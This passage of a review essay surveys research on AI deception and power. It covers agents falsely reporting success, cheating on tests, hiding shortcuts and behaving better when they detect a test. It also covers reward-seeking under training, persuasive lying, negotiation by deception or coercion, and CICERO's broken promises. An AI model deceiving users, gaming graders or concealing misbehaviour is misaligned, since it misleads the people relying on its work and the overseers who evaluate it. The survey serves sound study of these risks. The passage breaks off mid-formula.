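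Informed players also gained almost nothing by deceiving. They got a food room to themselves in 91% of games, with little difference between honest and deceptive players. The honest players did well partly because the others often didn't believe them. In 88% of the games with an honest informed player, somebody entered the death room anyway. But in a separate set of games, an open-weight model scored lower after researchers intervened to make it honest, partly because the other players believed its warnings and quickly took the food rooms. In the main games, deception was worth about the same to every model, yet the models chose it at very different rates, so the size of the reward can't explain the differences.

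### Giving agents a reason to mislead

A game may encourage models to treat deception as part of playing. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, used workplace tasks instead, in fields such as clinical trials and financial compliance. They wrote 1,532 tasks in two versions with the same facts, files and tools. The neutral version describes routine work, and the induced version adds one of four reasons to mislead:

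- **Pressure:** something bad will happen if the agent fails. For example, an editor warns that a missed deadline could lead to its replacement.
- **Incentive:** success brings a reward, such as a better ranking.
- **Opportunity:** nobody is likely to check, for instance because the system trusts whatever status the agent reports.
- **Conflict:** the agent has to be accurate but also satisfy a competing demand, such as a department's wish to keep its original conclusion.

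In one kind of task, an agent tries to download a file and its tool returns an error saying that the file doesn't exist. If the agent then reports a successful download, it has deceived its user. Because the failure is planted, every model has a failure it could hide, however capable it is.

The table gives the share of tasks in which each model deceived, first in the neutral version and then in the induced one:

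| Model | Using tools | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 19% → 78% | 7% → 44% | 51% → 99% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 24% → 81% | 4% → 22% | 22% → 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5% → 46% | 11% → 27% | 6% → 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% → 37% | 2% → 32% | 2% → 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% → 67% | 13% → 28% | 55% → 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% → 36% | 22% → 68% | 53% → 79% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9% → 36% | 20% → 64% | 58% → 83% |
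| Grok 4.5 | 6% → 55% | 5% → 40% | 3% → 100% |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 5% → 27% | 2% → 11% | 33% → 94% |

Adding a reason to mislead raised the deception rate for every model on every kind of task, by about 42 percentage points on average. In the tool-use tasks, incentives had the strongest effect on eight of the nine models.

The effect of capability depended on the task. When Xu and colleagues compared deception rates with each model's scores on similar work, stronger models tended to deceive less in the induced tool-use tasks and slightly more in coding. In long tasks, so many rates were near 100% that capability could make little visible difference. Results were also mixed within the three families that had more than one model. When the most and least capable models in each family are compared on each kind of induced task, the stronger model deceived more often in four of the nine comparisons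 and less often in five.

The tool-use result is evidence that better reasoning can sometimes support honesty, and another experiment suggests how. Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 tasks with an incentive to mislead, then added the other three inducements one after another. Its deception rate fell from 59% to 19%, while outright refusals rose from 24% to 57%. Many of its responses included safety warnings, so it may have recognised that somebody was trying to get it to do something wrong, which a weaker model might have missed. However, the experiment used only one model, and that model deceived in most tasks when given a single ordinary incentive.

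DecepEval's induced rates measure more than uninstructed deception. Telling an agent that a department wants to keep its conclusion comes close to telling it what to report. The coding tasks also count exploiting flaws in a test as deception, though this needn't mislead anyone. Claude Fable 5 judged the results, including those of three other Claude models, but its judgments matched human reviewers' in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

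We can learn little about a model from a single deception rate, because which of two models deceives more can depend on the study. In Four Bridges, GPT-5.6 Terra deceived in 6% of games and Sol in 90%. In DecepEval's induced long tasks, Terra deceived in 85% and Sol in 48%.

### How training could raise the rate

The effect of reinforcement learning on honesty depends on how often the grader catches false claims. Suppose a purchasing agent in training fails to find a cheaper supplier. If it admits this, it scores 0. If it falsely claims success, it scores 1 when the grader believes it and −1 when the grader catches it. If the grader catches a share q of false claims, a false claim scores 1 − 2q on average. Training will therefore encourage false claims if the grader catches fewer than half of them, and discourage them if it catches more. A stronger model may lower q by making claims that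 are harder to check, though developers can raise it by checking more carefully.

Besides a habit of claiming success, the agent could learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader will reward and providing it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a model that aims to please the grader and a model that aims to do what its developers intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

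Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what a model believed. They took copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from early and late in a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. They then trained each copy further on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one version of the experiment, the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences were swapped. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor.

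| Copy of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. This is the best evidence that training can increase the propensity to deceive, because the experiment follows one model through one training run. The later copy was also more capable, so the experiment doesn't completely separate training from capability. But Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless choices of coding style, where later copies increasingly sided with the grader against users or leadership. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and leadership, the later copies' behaviour changed comparatively little, so they hadn't simply become better at acting on whatever they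 had read.

The last column of the table shows that late in training, o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty, more often than the early copy did. Training had made its honesty depend more on what it expected the grader to reward. A model like this could lie more than its predecessor in one setting and less in another, as the stronger models in DecepEval did.

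A comparison of two sibling DeepSeek models gives similar evidence about cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 leading models on tasks with tempting shortcuts. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained heavily with reinforcement learning. R1-Zero cheated substantially more on the same tasks than its sibling DeepSeek-V3, which did not have that training.

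### Newer models that cheat less

An agent that takes a forbidden shortcut deceives if it presents the result as proper work or denies the shortcut when asked. If it reports the shortcut, it has cheated without deceiving anyone. Studies of cheating are still useful here, because an agent that has cheated usually has a reason to hide it.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results suggesting that some of the newest models rarely cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated as an agent, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates. InternetUA's Ukrainian-language report, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються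 шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that cheating inevitably grows with capability, since GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are among the strongest publicly available models. Stronger models may cheat less because they have less need to. For example, a weak model that fails at 60% of its tasks and cheats on 20% of those will cheat on 12% of all tasks. A stronger model that fails at only 10% but cheats on 50% of those will cheat on 5% of all tasks. The stronger model cheats less overall, even though it is much more likely to cheat when it is stuck.

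Impossible tasks remove this advantage, because no model can succeed at them honestly. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own safety report, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. On impossible computer-use tasks, it cheated on 13%, compared with 24% for Opus 4.6. So having less need to cheat doesn't fully explain why the newer model cheated less. When the instructions also told the models not to cheat, Mythos Preview's cheating rate on the coding problems fell to 20%, while Opus 4.6's fell only to 37.5%.

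Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, but that Fable 5 was a step back.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear trend with capability either. In July 2026 it reported on how often models broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests, without any prompt to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* concludes that every model it examined attempted to cheat some of the time, and that its training, including alignment training, probably shapes this behaviour substantially. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs per model:

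| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Chance could move each of these rates by about 3 percentage points, so the differences between models from the same developer mean little. But OpenAI's three models averaged 12.7% and Anthropic's two averaged 8.5%. If the runs were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

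AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some of these answers may have been lies, but others may have been sincere, since AISI thinks some models could have misunderstood the rules. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by Thaman that 72% of cheating episodes came with a written justification, which suggests that models often treat short cuts as legitimate problem-solving. A model that believes its short cut was allowed isn't lying when it says it did nothing wrong, but the person relying on its work may be just as badly misled.

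### Models that recognise a test

A model with enough situational awareness may behave better because it detects that its behaviour is being measured. To test this, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

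The post describes its results as very tentative, and the sentence is a much more obvious clue than most tests contain. Even without that sentence, Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1, so test awareness doesn't account for all of the improvement. But the result does make a low cheating rate weaker evidence of honesty for Fable 5.2 than it would have been for Fable 5.1. peralice also found that some of Fable 5.2's apparently honest solutions came with false descriptions of what the code did, which a test that counted only forbidden shortcuts would have missed.

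Results for the same model vary considerably between tests. Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs but in about 30% of runs on peralice's benchmark. The tasks differ in many ways, so awareness of being tested is only one possible reason for the gap.

A reward-seeking model has a particular reason to do well in tests, because the tester is another grader to please. Højmark and colleagues found one model reasoning that it should side with users because graders would reward this. They gave the models false beliefs through training rather than in the prompt, partly to avoid such responses.

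Tests can also overstate deception. A model that recognises Four Bridges as a game may think deception is acceptable there and still be honest with a real customer. Casey and colleagues mention this possibility, but they also expect models that suspect a test to deceive less, which would make their figures too low. The size of both effects is unknown. Measuring deception is harder still if stronger models also leave fewer traces. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report for that model, describes the model as attempting misbehaviour less often but hiding it better. If that is right, some of the decline in measured misbehaviour could be a decline in detection.

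### Capability or training?

Training predicts the rate of deception better than capability does. A developer's stronger models deceive more than its weaker ones in some tests and less in others. Models of similar ability from different developers can behave very differently. For example, Claude Opus 5 deceived twice as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in DecepEval's induced coding tasks, though Xu and colleagues describe Claude and GPT models as similarly able at coding. Reinforcement learning changed o3's behaviour substantially within a single training run.

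However, "training" is partly a label for differences that outsiders can't explain. Developers publish little about how they train their models, so AISI, like Taylor and Bergen, infers the importance of training mainly from the lack of a clear pattern with capability or size. Only Højmark and colleagues could examine the same model at different stages of training. Someone who knew a model's developer but not what its graders rewarded would still struggle to predict how often it would lie.

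The situation often affects a model's deception rate more than its capability does. Adding one inducement raised Grok 4.5's deception rate in long tasks from 3% to nearly 100%, and changing or adding one sentence in each player's prompt cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate in Four Bridges from 90% to zero. Both changes were larger than any difference between a developer's stronger and weaker models in DecepEval.

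Capability seems to affect when models deceive more consistently than how often they do. Taylor and Bergen's better reasoners concentrated their false messages where these could benefit them, and o3 became much more responsive to its grader's preferences as training went on. Such selectivity can make deception more profitable even if it becomes rarer. If a purchasing agent invents a quote in ten of every hundred negotiations, regardless of the order, and each lie saves $900, it gains $9,000. An agent that lies only once per hundred negotiations, about an order where it can save $50,000, gains more than five times as much with a tenth of the deception rate.

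## Does deceiving move others more than honest persuasion or threats?

The value of deception as a route to power depends on how much more it achieves than honest persuasion or threats. Even a purchasing agent that lies only about its largest orders may win discounts that it could have won by honest persuasion or a threat.

Experiments on people have mostly compared honest persuasion with deceptive persuasion. The comparison of deception with threats comes from experiments in which AI agents negotiate with each other.

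### What makes AI systems persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Each participant rated a political statement on a 100-point scale, chatted with a model that argued for one side, and rated the statement again. On average across versions of the experiment, the conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no such conversation.

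The models were most persuasive when told to provide information and evidence. That instruction, one of eight tested, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for telling the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Other instructions included telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra movement, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point in total. Larger models gained about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computation used to train them, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

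Whatever made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Of two versions of GPT-4o, the more persuasive one made accurate claims 12.5 percentage points less often. When it was told to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points. In those conditions, models made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

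Volume also explains much of AI systems' lead over human experts in persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people held text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. Randomly chosen members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, and AI systems by about 13. After eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters reached 9.7. The AI's lead over these coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers limited it to human length and speed, about 50 words every minute and a half, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

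### Are false claims more persuasive than true ones?

Accuracy could fall as persuasion rises because falsehoods persuade better, or because a model that makes many claims runs out of true ones. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. It became 0.7 points less persuasive, a difference that chance could explain. The test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the versions of the experiment, making more inaccurate claims didn't predict more persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

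The contest with human experts supports the same conclusion. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and people could hardly tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims therefore seem to persuade about as well as true ones, and a speaker who is willing to invent evidence never runs out of it. However, some of the inaccurate claims may have been honest mistakes.

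An older experiment, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones. Participants were 1,192 Americans who judged news headlines and trivia, then saw a verdict from GPT-3, with or without a short explanation. They found deceptive explanations less credible when the explanation didn't logically support the verdict. The study's materials give some reason to doubt the result. One example treats the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true, and labels as deceptive the explanation that the box is painted bright orange. Flight recorders are in fact orange, so at least one of the explanations counted as a successful deception may have corrected a false belief.

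Money was at stake on both sides in a quiz run by Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, whose authors include Park. The quiz takers earned more for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each of ten questions, chance decided whether the persuader argued for the right answer or the wrong one, and the human persuaders earned a bonus for success. The table shows how often the 888 quiz takers answered correctly:

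| Quiz takers' partner | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Claude's truthful arguments removed 41% of the errors that people would have made alone, while its lies spoiled only 22% of the answers they would have got right. For human persuaders, the figures were 26% and 11%. By this measure, truthful arguments were about twice as effective as lies, presumably because they agreed with what listeners already knew. Claude's lies still changed more answers overall, 15.1 percentage points compared with 12.2 for its truthful arguments, because people working alone got 70% of the questions right, so there were more correct answers to overturn than errors to fix.

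Lying also became less effective with repetition. When Claude argued for wrong answers, the share of quiz takers who followed it fell by 1.6 percentage points with each question, with no clear fall when it argued for right answers. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it. After such a question they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. This looks like the loss of trust that makes it risky to lie to someone you deal with repeatedly, although people who know more may simply be both better at catching Claude and harder to persuade. Oddly, quiz takers were no less likely to follow human persuaders after such a question.

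### Arguing for a false conclusion

A conspiracy theory is a harder test for a persuader than a political opinion, because the evidence usually favours one side. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI system then argued either for it or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table gives the average change in belief on a 100-point scale, and the share of claims that were false when the model argued for the theory:

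| Model | Arguing for | Arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

When GPT-4o was free to invent evidence, it was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. However, debunking more often led to very large changes of mind. In the experiment with the safeguards removed, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

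Telling GPT-4o to use only true claims cut its success at promoting conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds, but had little effect on its debunking. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which it didn't argue for the theory at all. In the rest, it kept 64% of its usual effect by paltering, or misleading with true statements, so the instruction stopped most of the lying but not the deception. The 64% may overstate how well paltering works in general, because GPT-4o may have been more willing to argue for theories that had some evidence.

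Among the newer models, too, more false claims did not mean more persuasion. Of the three in the table, Claude Opus 4.6 made the fewest false claims and had the largest effect when promoting theories. A fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote them and argued against them instead, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

While deception went unnoticed, it also increased people's trust in AI. Trust rose slightly more after the standard and jailbroken versions of GPT-4o had argued for a theory than after they had argued against it, though the difference was clear only for the jailbroken version. But when a second conversation corrected the jailbroken model's false claims, belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started.

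### From belief to action

Power, in Dahl's sense, concerns what people do, so changing someone's opinion counts as power only if it leads to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems urge 14,779 British adults to support real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, people had to enter their names and email addresses on a separate website. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. By Dahl's measure, the AI's power over signing was about 0.13 in the first and 0.20 in the second.

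Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on attitudes was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signatures (a correlation of 0.05). Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of eight strategies. Letting the model combine all the techniques raised it the most, by 23.7 points. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had been unconvinced, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed. A deceiver who changes opinions with invented facts may therefore gain less than opinion surveys suggest.

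In the last of the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. Debunking raised the share of people willing to post against the theory by about 22 percentage points. Promoting the theory had much less effect on posts in its favour, even with Claude and Grok, which had changed beliefs at least as much by promoting theories as by debunking them. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately suspect. This could be a serious obstacle for a deceiver that needs its victims to recruit others, as in Park's scenario of a growing coalition. But for ethical reasons nobody actually posted anything, so the experiment measured only what people said they would do.

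Most of the effects on opinion faded. In the 2025 political experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the contest with human experts. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. None of these follow-ups compared true beliefs with false ones.

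The results of an action can last after the opinion that led to it has faded. In the same research, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate, but the charity kept the original donations.

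### Training for sales, votes and attention

In the experiments so far, researchers told the models which side to argue. A company could also train a model on whatever its customers respond to, without mentioning deception. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether this kind of training still leads to falsehoods. They instructed two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to stay truthful while writing sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou then trained the models to write more like the winning versions and, in one variant, to predict what the audience had thought.

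The table shows the results for that variant. The gain is how far above 50% the trained model's win rate rose against its untrained self:

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Messages with falsehoods, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
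| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases. In one, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as a 188.6% rise in falsehoods in Qwen's social media posts. Even after that rise, GPT-4o, which did the checking, found no falsehoods in about 95% of the posts.

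The added falsehoods can explain only a small part of most of the gains. Training raised the win rate of Llama's sales pitches by 5.9 percentage points, but it raised the share that misdescribed the product by only 0.3 points. Even if every extra false pitch turned a certain loss into a certain win, the falsehoods would account for 0.3 of the 5.9 points. By the same reasoning, falsehoods account for at most 3.1 of the 7.5 points gained by Qwen's social media posts. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. Unless GPT-4o missed a great many falsehoods, the models mostly won by writing more appealing messages.

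The gains also held with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). A company pleased with such a result might never check whether the descriptions were still true. Training for persuasion can therefore make a model habitually deceptive even when the deception adds little to sales.

### Two agents schedule a meeting

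Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, compared deception, persuasion and coercion by having AI agents use them on each other. In one setting, two agents arrange a meeting on behalf of their users. Each agent can hold a time slot, and they have a deal once both hold the same one. If they don't reach a deal within 12 turns, there is no meeting. One agent tries to influence the other, and it scores 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for another slot its user finds acceptable, and 0 for no deal or a slot that is bad for its user.

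In the baseline runs, the researchers told this agent to negotiate fairly. In the others, they told it to get its preferred slot by persuasion, deception or coercion. For coercion, they also gave it tools for putting pressure on its counterpart, such as filing a negative report about working with it. Six models took turns as the influencer and three as the target, for about 2,000 runs of each kind:

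| Instruction to the influencer | Preferred slot | Acceptable slot | No deal | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 2.7% | 96.8% | 0% | 0.51 |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 28.7% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% | 0.78 |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 1.8% | 44.7% | 0.54 |

Deception gained the influencer more than persuasion or coercion did. All three won the preferred slot much more often than fair negotiation, but they also caused talks to break down. Compared with the usual compromise, the influencer gains 0.5 by winning the preferred slot and loses 0.5 if talks break down. Persuasion won the slot in about 34 more runs out of every 100 than fair negotiation did and ended without a deal in about 35 more, so it gained nothing overall. Coercion came out only slightly ahead, but its runs were limited to eight turns instead of 12, so some of its breakdowns might have become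 deals with more time. Deception won the slot in 67 more runs out of every 100 and broke down in only 13 more.

Talks broke down because the influencer refused to compromise. In every run that ended without a deal, it kept its preferred slot until the end. Fair negotiators gave way in nearly every run, but agents told to coerce did so in only 1–3%. Deception succeeded because the other agent gave in, not because deceivers were more flexible. They moved from their preferred slot less often than persuaders did.

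Deception's advantage was largest when the target was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which accepted the influencer's preferred slot in about 1% of persuasion runs, 13% of coercion runs and 53% of deception runs. It usually answered persuasion by offering a slot that suited both users, but the influencer often refused, and 62% of those talks failed, compared with 83% under coercion. The other two targets, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini, were easier to influence by any method and accepted the influencer's preferred slot in more than 80% of deception runs.

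When one agent reviewed another's request, deception raised approval by about 36 percentage points, persuasion by about 18 and coercion by about 15. These figures cover only runs in which the agent followed its instructions.

These results show how well agents can use each method, not how often they would choose it, because Smith and colleagues told them which one to use. The agents also did not always keep to their assigned method. Although the researchers forbade persuaders to make things up, 57% of the persuasion runs in the review settings contained a false claim. The 18-point figure excludes those runs, but the scheduling table has no such filter, so if persuaders lied there too, honest persuasion may do even worse than the table suggests. In the coercion runs, some agents rarely threatened anyone, and the two Claude models almost never did, so some of the apparent effect of threats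 may come from stubbornness.

The agents also had only one meeting to arrange, so a deceiver, like the one-time buyer, had no future trust to lose.

### Does better persuasion make lying less necessary?

Lies easily beat honest persuasion in the scheduling negotiation but not in the experiments on people. Human and AI listeners may differ, but a more likely reason is that the truth was less useful to the persuader in the negotiation. People on both sides of most political questions have plenty of true facts to cite. Two agents with a good compromise available have much less to argue about, and neither can honestly rule the compromise out. An agent can rule it out by lying, for example by saying that the user is busy at every other time.

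Persuasive skill helps both honest speakers and liars, so whether it makes lying more attractive depends on which of them it helps more. Suppose a more persuasive purchasing agent can win a $600 discount by offering to pay early, up from $400, while the share of suppliers that believe its invented quotes rises from 85% to 88%. With the earlier figures for a regular customer, the lie's expected gain rises from $370 to about $500, so honesty's advantage grows from $30 to about $100. For a buyer that deals only once, the lie's expected gain rises from $820 to about $860. Lying is still the better choice, but its advantage shrinks from $420 to about $260.

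If nothing true the agent could say would lower the price, becoming more persuasive helps it only if it lies. As an agent gets better at persuading, it therefore has less need to deceive when the truth supports its goal, but gains more from deceiving when the truth doesn't. Requiring GPT-4o to argue truthfully reduced its effect only slightly when it debunked conspiracy theories, but removed most of its effect when it promoted them.

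An AI system seeking power for a purpose people would reject could not win their support by honestly explaining that purpose. It could still honestly persuade them of other things, such as that it does good work and saves them money, while not mentioning why it sought power. This would be deception by omission, and the more persuasive the system was about other things, the fewer lies it would need to tell. Counting its false statements could then make the system seem more honest as it became more persuasive, even though it was still hiding its purpose.

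## Has deception brought AI systems money, allies or control?

Smith and colleagues ran the same scheduling negotiations with and without deception, so they could measure what deception added. Most of the best-known cases of AI systems that deceived and then won lack such a comparison, so it's hard to tell how much the systems would have gained without deceiving.

### CICERO and the promise to England

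In *Diplomacy*, seven players control the powers of Europe on the eve of the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and are free to break their promises. A player wins by holding 18 of the board's 34 supply centres. The players start out roughly equal in strength, so anyone who wants to expand needs allies.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Meta's CICERO, which combines a language model with strategic reasoning. Its developers called it "largely honest and helpful". They trained it on messages selected for truthfulness and had it write messages that matched the moves it was planning. Mike Lewis of Meta said that it was "designed to never intentionally backstab", although "sometimes it changes its mind" (quoted in Rock Paper Shotgun, *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*).

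CICERO had already planned the attack with Germany when it made its promise to England, so a change of mind doesn't explain the broken promise. Park and colleagues add that once England believed the promise, CICERO told Germany it was ready to attack. CICERO finished that game first, with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Park and colleagues conclude that repeated deception helped it win. This is plausible, since an opponent who expects help is easier to attack, but one victory can't show how CICERO would have done without lying.

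Other evidence suggests that CICERO won mainly through tactics. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports 24 games in which people played against several copies of CICERO, and a copy won 20 of them. CICERO held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if it had played only as well as the people. Yet it seems to have broken commitments less often than they did. An automatic detector flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of CICERO's messages to people, compared with 1.2% of people's messages to CICERO and 1.5% of their messages to each other. Only about half of the detector's flags were correct, so these rates are rough. When CICERO suggested a move that a person hadn't planned, it persuaded them 10.9% of the time, about half as often as another person did. People also told CICERO 273 lies and still lost most of the games.

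Wongkamjan and colleagues also measured how much communication helped CICERO, using 180 games in which three of the seven copies playing could send messages. The most useful kind of message, limited to discussing moves, gained a copy about 0.2 more supply centres than random messages from old games did, a difference that chance could easily explain. Playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8. If all of CICERO's communication added so little, its lies can't have added much in these games. But people may be easier to mislead than copies of CICERO, so the result doesn't rule out larger gains against them.

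Lying less may even have made CICERO stronger. Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* reports that early versions were more deceptive and played poorly, but improved greatly after researchers added filters to reduce the lying. Noam Brown, one of the developers, said that experienced players see *Diplomacy* as a game about trust. The developers may have improved other parts of the program at the same time, so the filters might not account for all of the improvement. The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* calls CICERO "almost entirely honest", which is hard to reconcile with what happened to England. It also argues that honesty works well in this game only while opponents don't know that a player will never betray them.

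### Silence, excuses and false friendship

CICERO could mislead people by staying silent. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop it, explains in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that when CICERO had decided to attack an ally, any honest message would have revealed the plan. A filter rejected messages that would hurt CICERO's position, so it sent nothing. In the next round it would often apologise for not having seen the ally's message in time. Many players accepted this as an honest mistake and kept working with CICERO, which by then was in a much better position. The excuse stopped working when CICERO used it repeatedly on the same player.

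CICERO's silence protected the attack, which won territory, and its excuse helped preserve the ally's future trust, which it would normally lose after a betrayal. Zijlstra's account is the clearest description of CICERO keeping an ally through a falsehood, though he gives no figures for how often this happened or how many supply centres CICERO gained from it.

Zijlstra himself fell for a deception that used no words. Diplodocus, another Meta program, plays a version of *Diplomacy* in which players can't talk. In one game it moved into his territory, which he would normally have treated as an act of war. It then repeatedly supported his units when this served no tactical purpose, and he took the support as an offer of friendship. He began cooperating and left himself slightly exposed, and Diplodocus attacked at once. He had lowered his guard because of the support, so some of Diplodocus's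 gain probably came from it. It is unclear from his account whether Diplodocus had planned the attack from the start or attacked because an opening appeared.

Researchers can estimate what a single lie of this kind is worth. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, use the part of CICERO that predicts how well each player will do after a given set of moves. Suppose a deceiver *j* asks a victim *i* to make the move âᵢ, when the victim would otherwise have made the move aᵢ. The deceiver secretly plans to make the move aⱼ. Its gain, which they call the "edge", is

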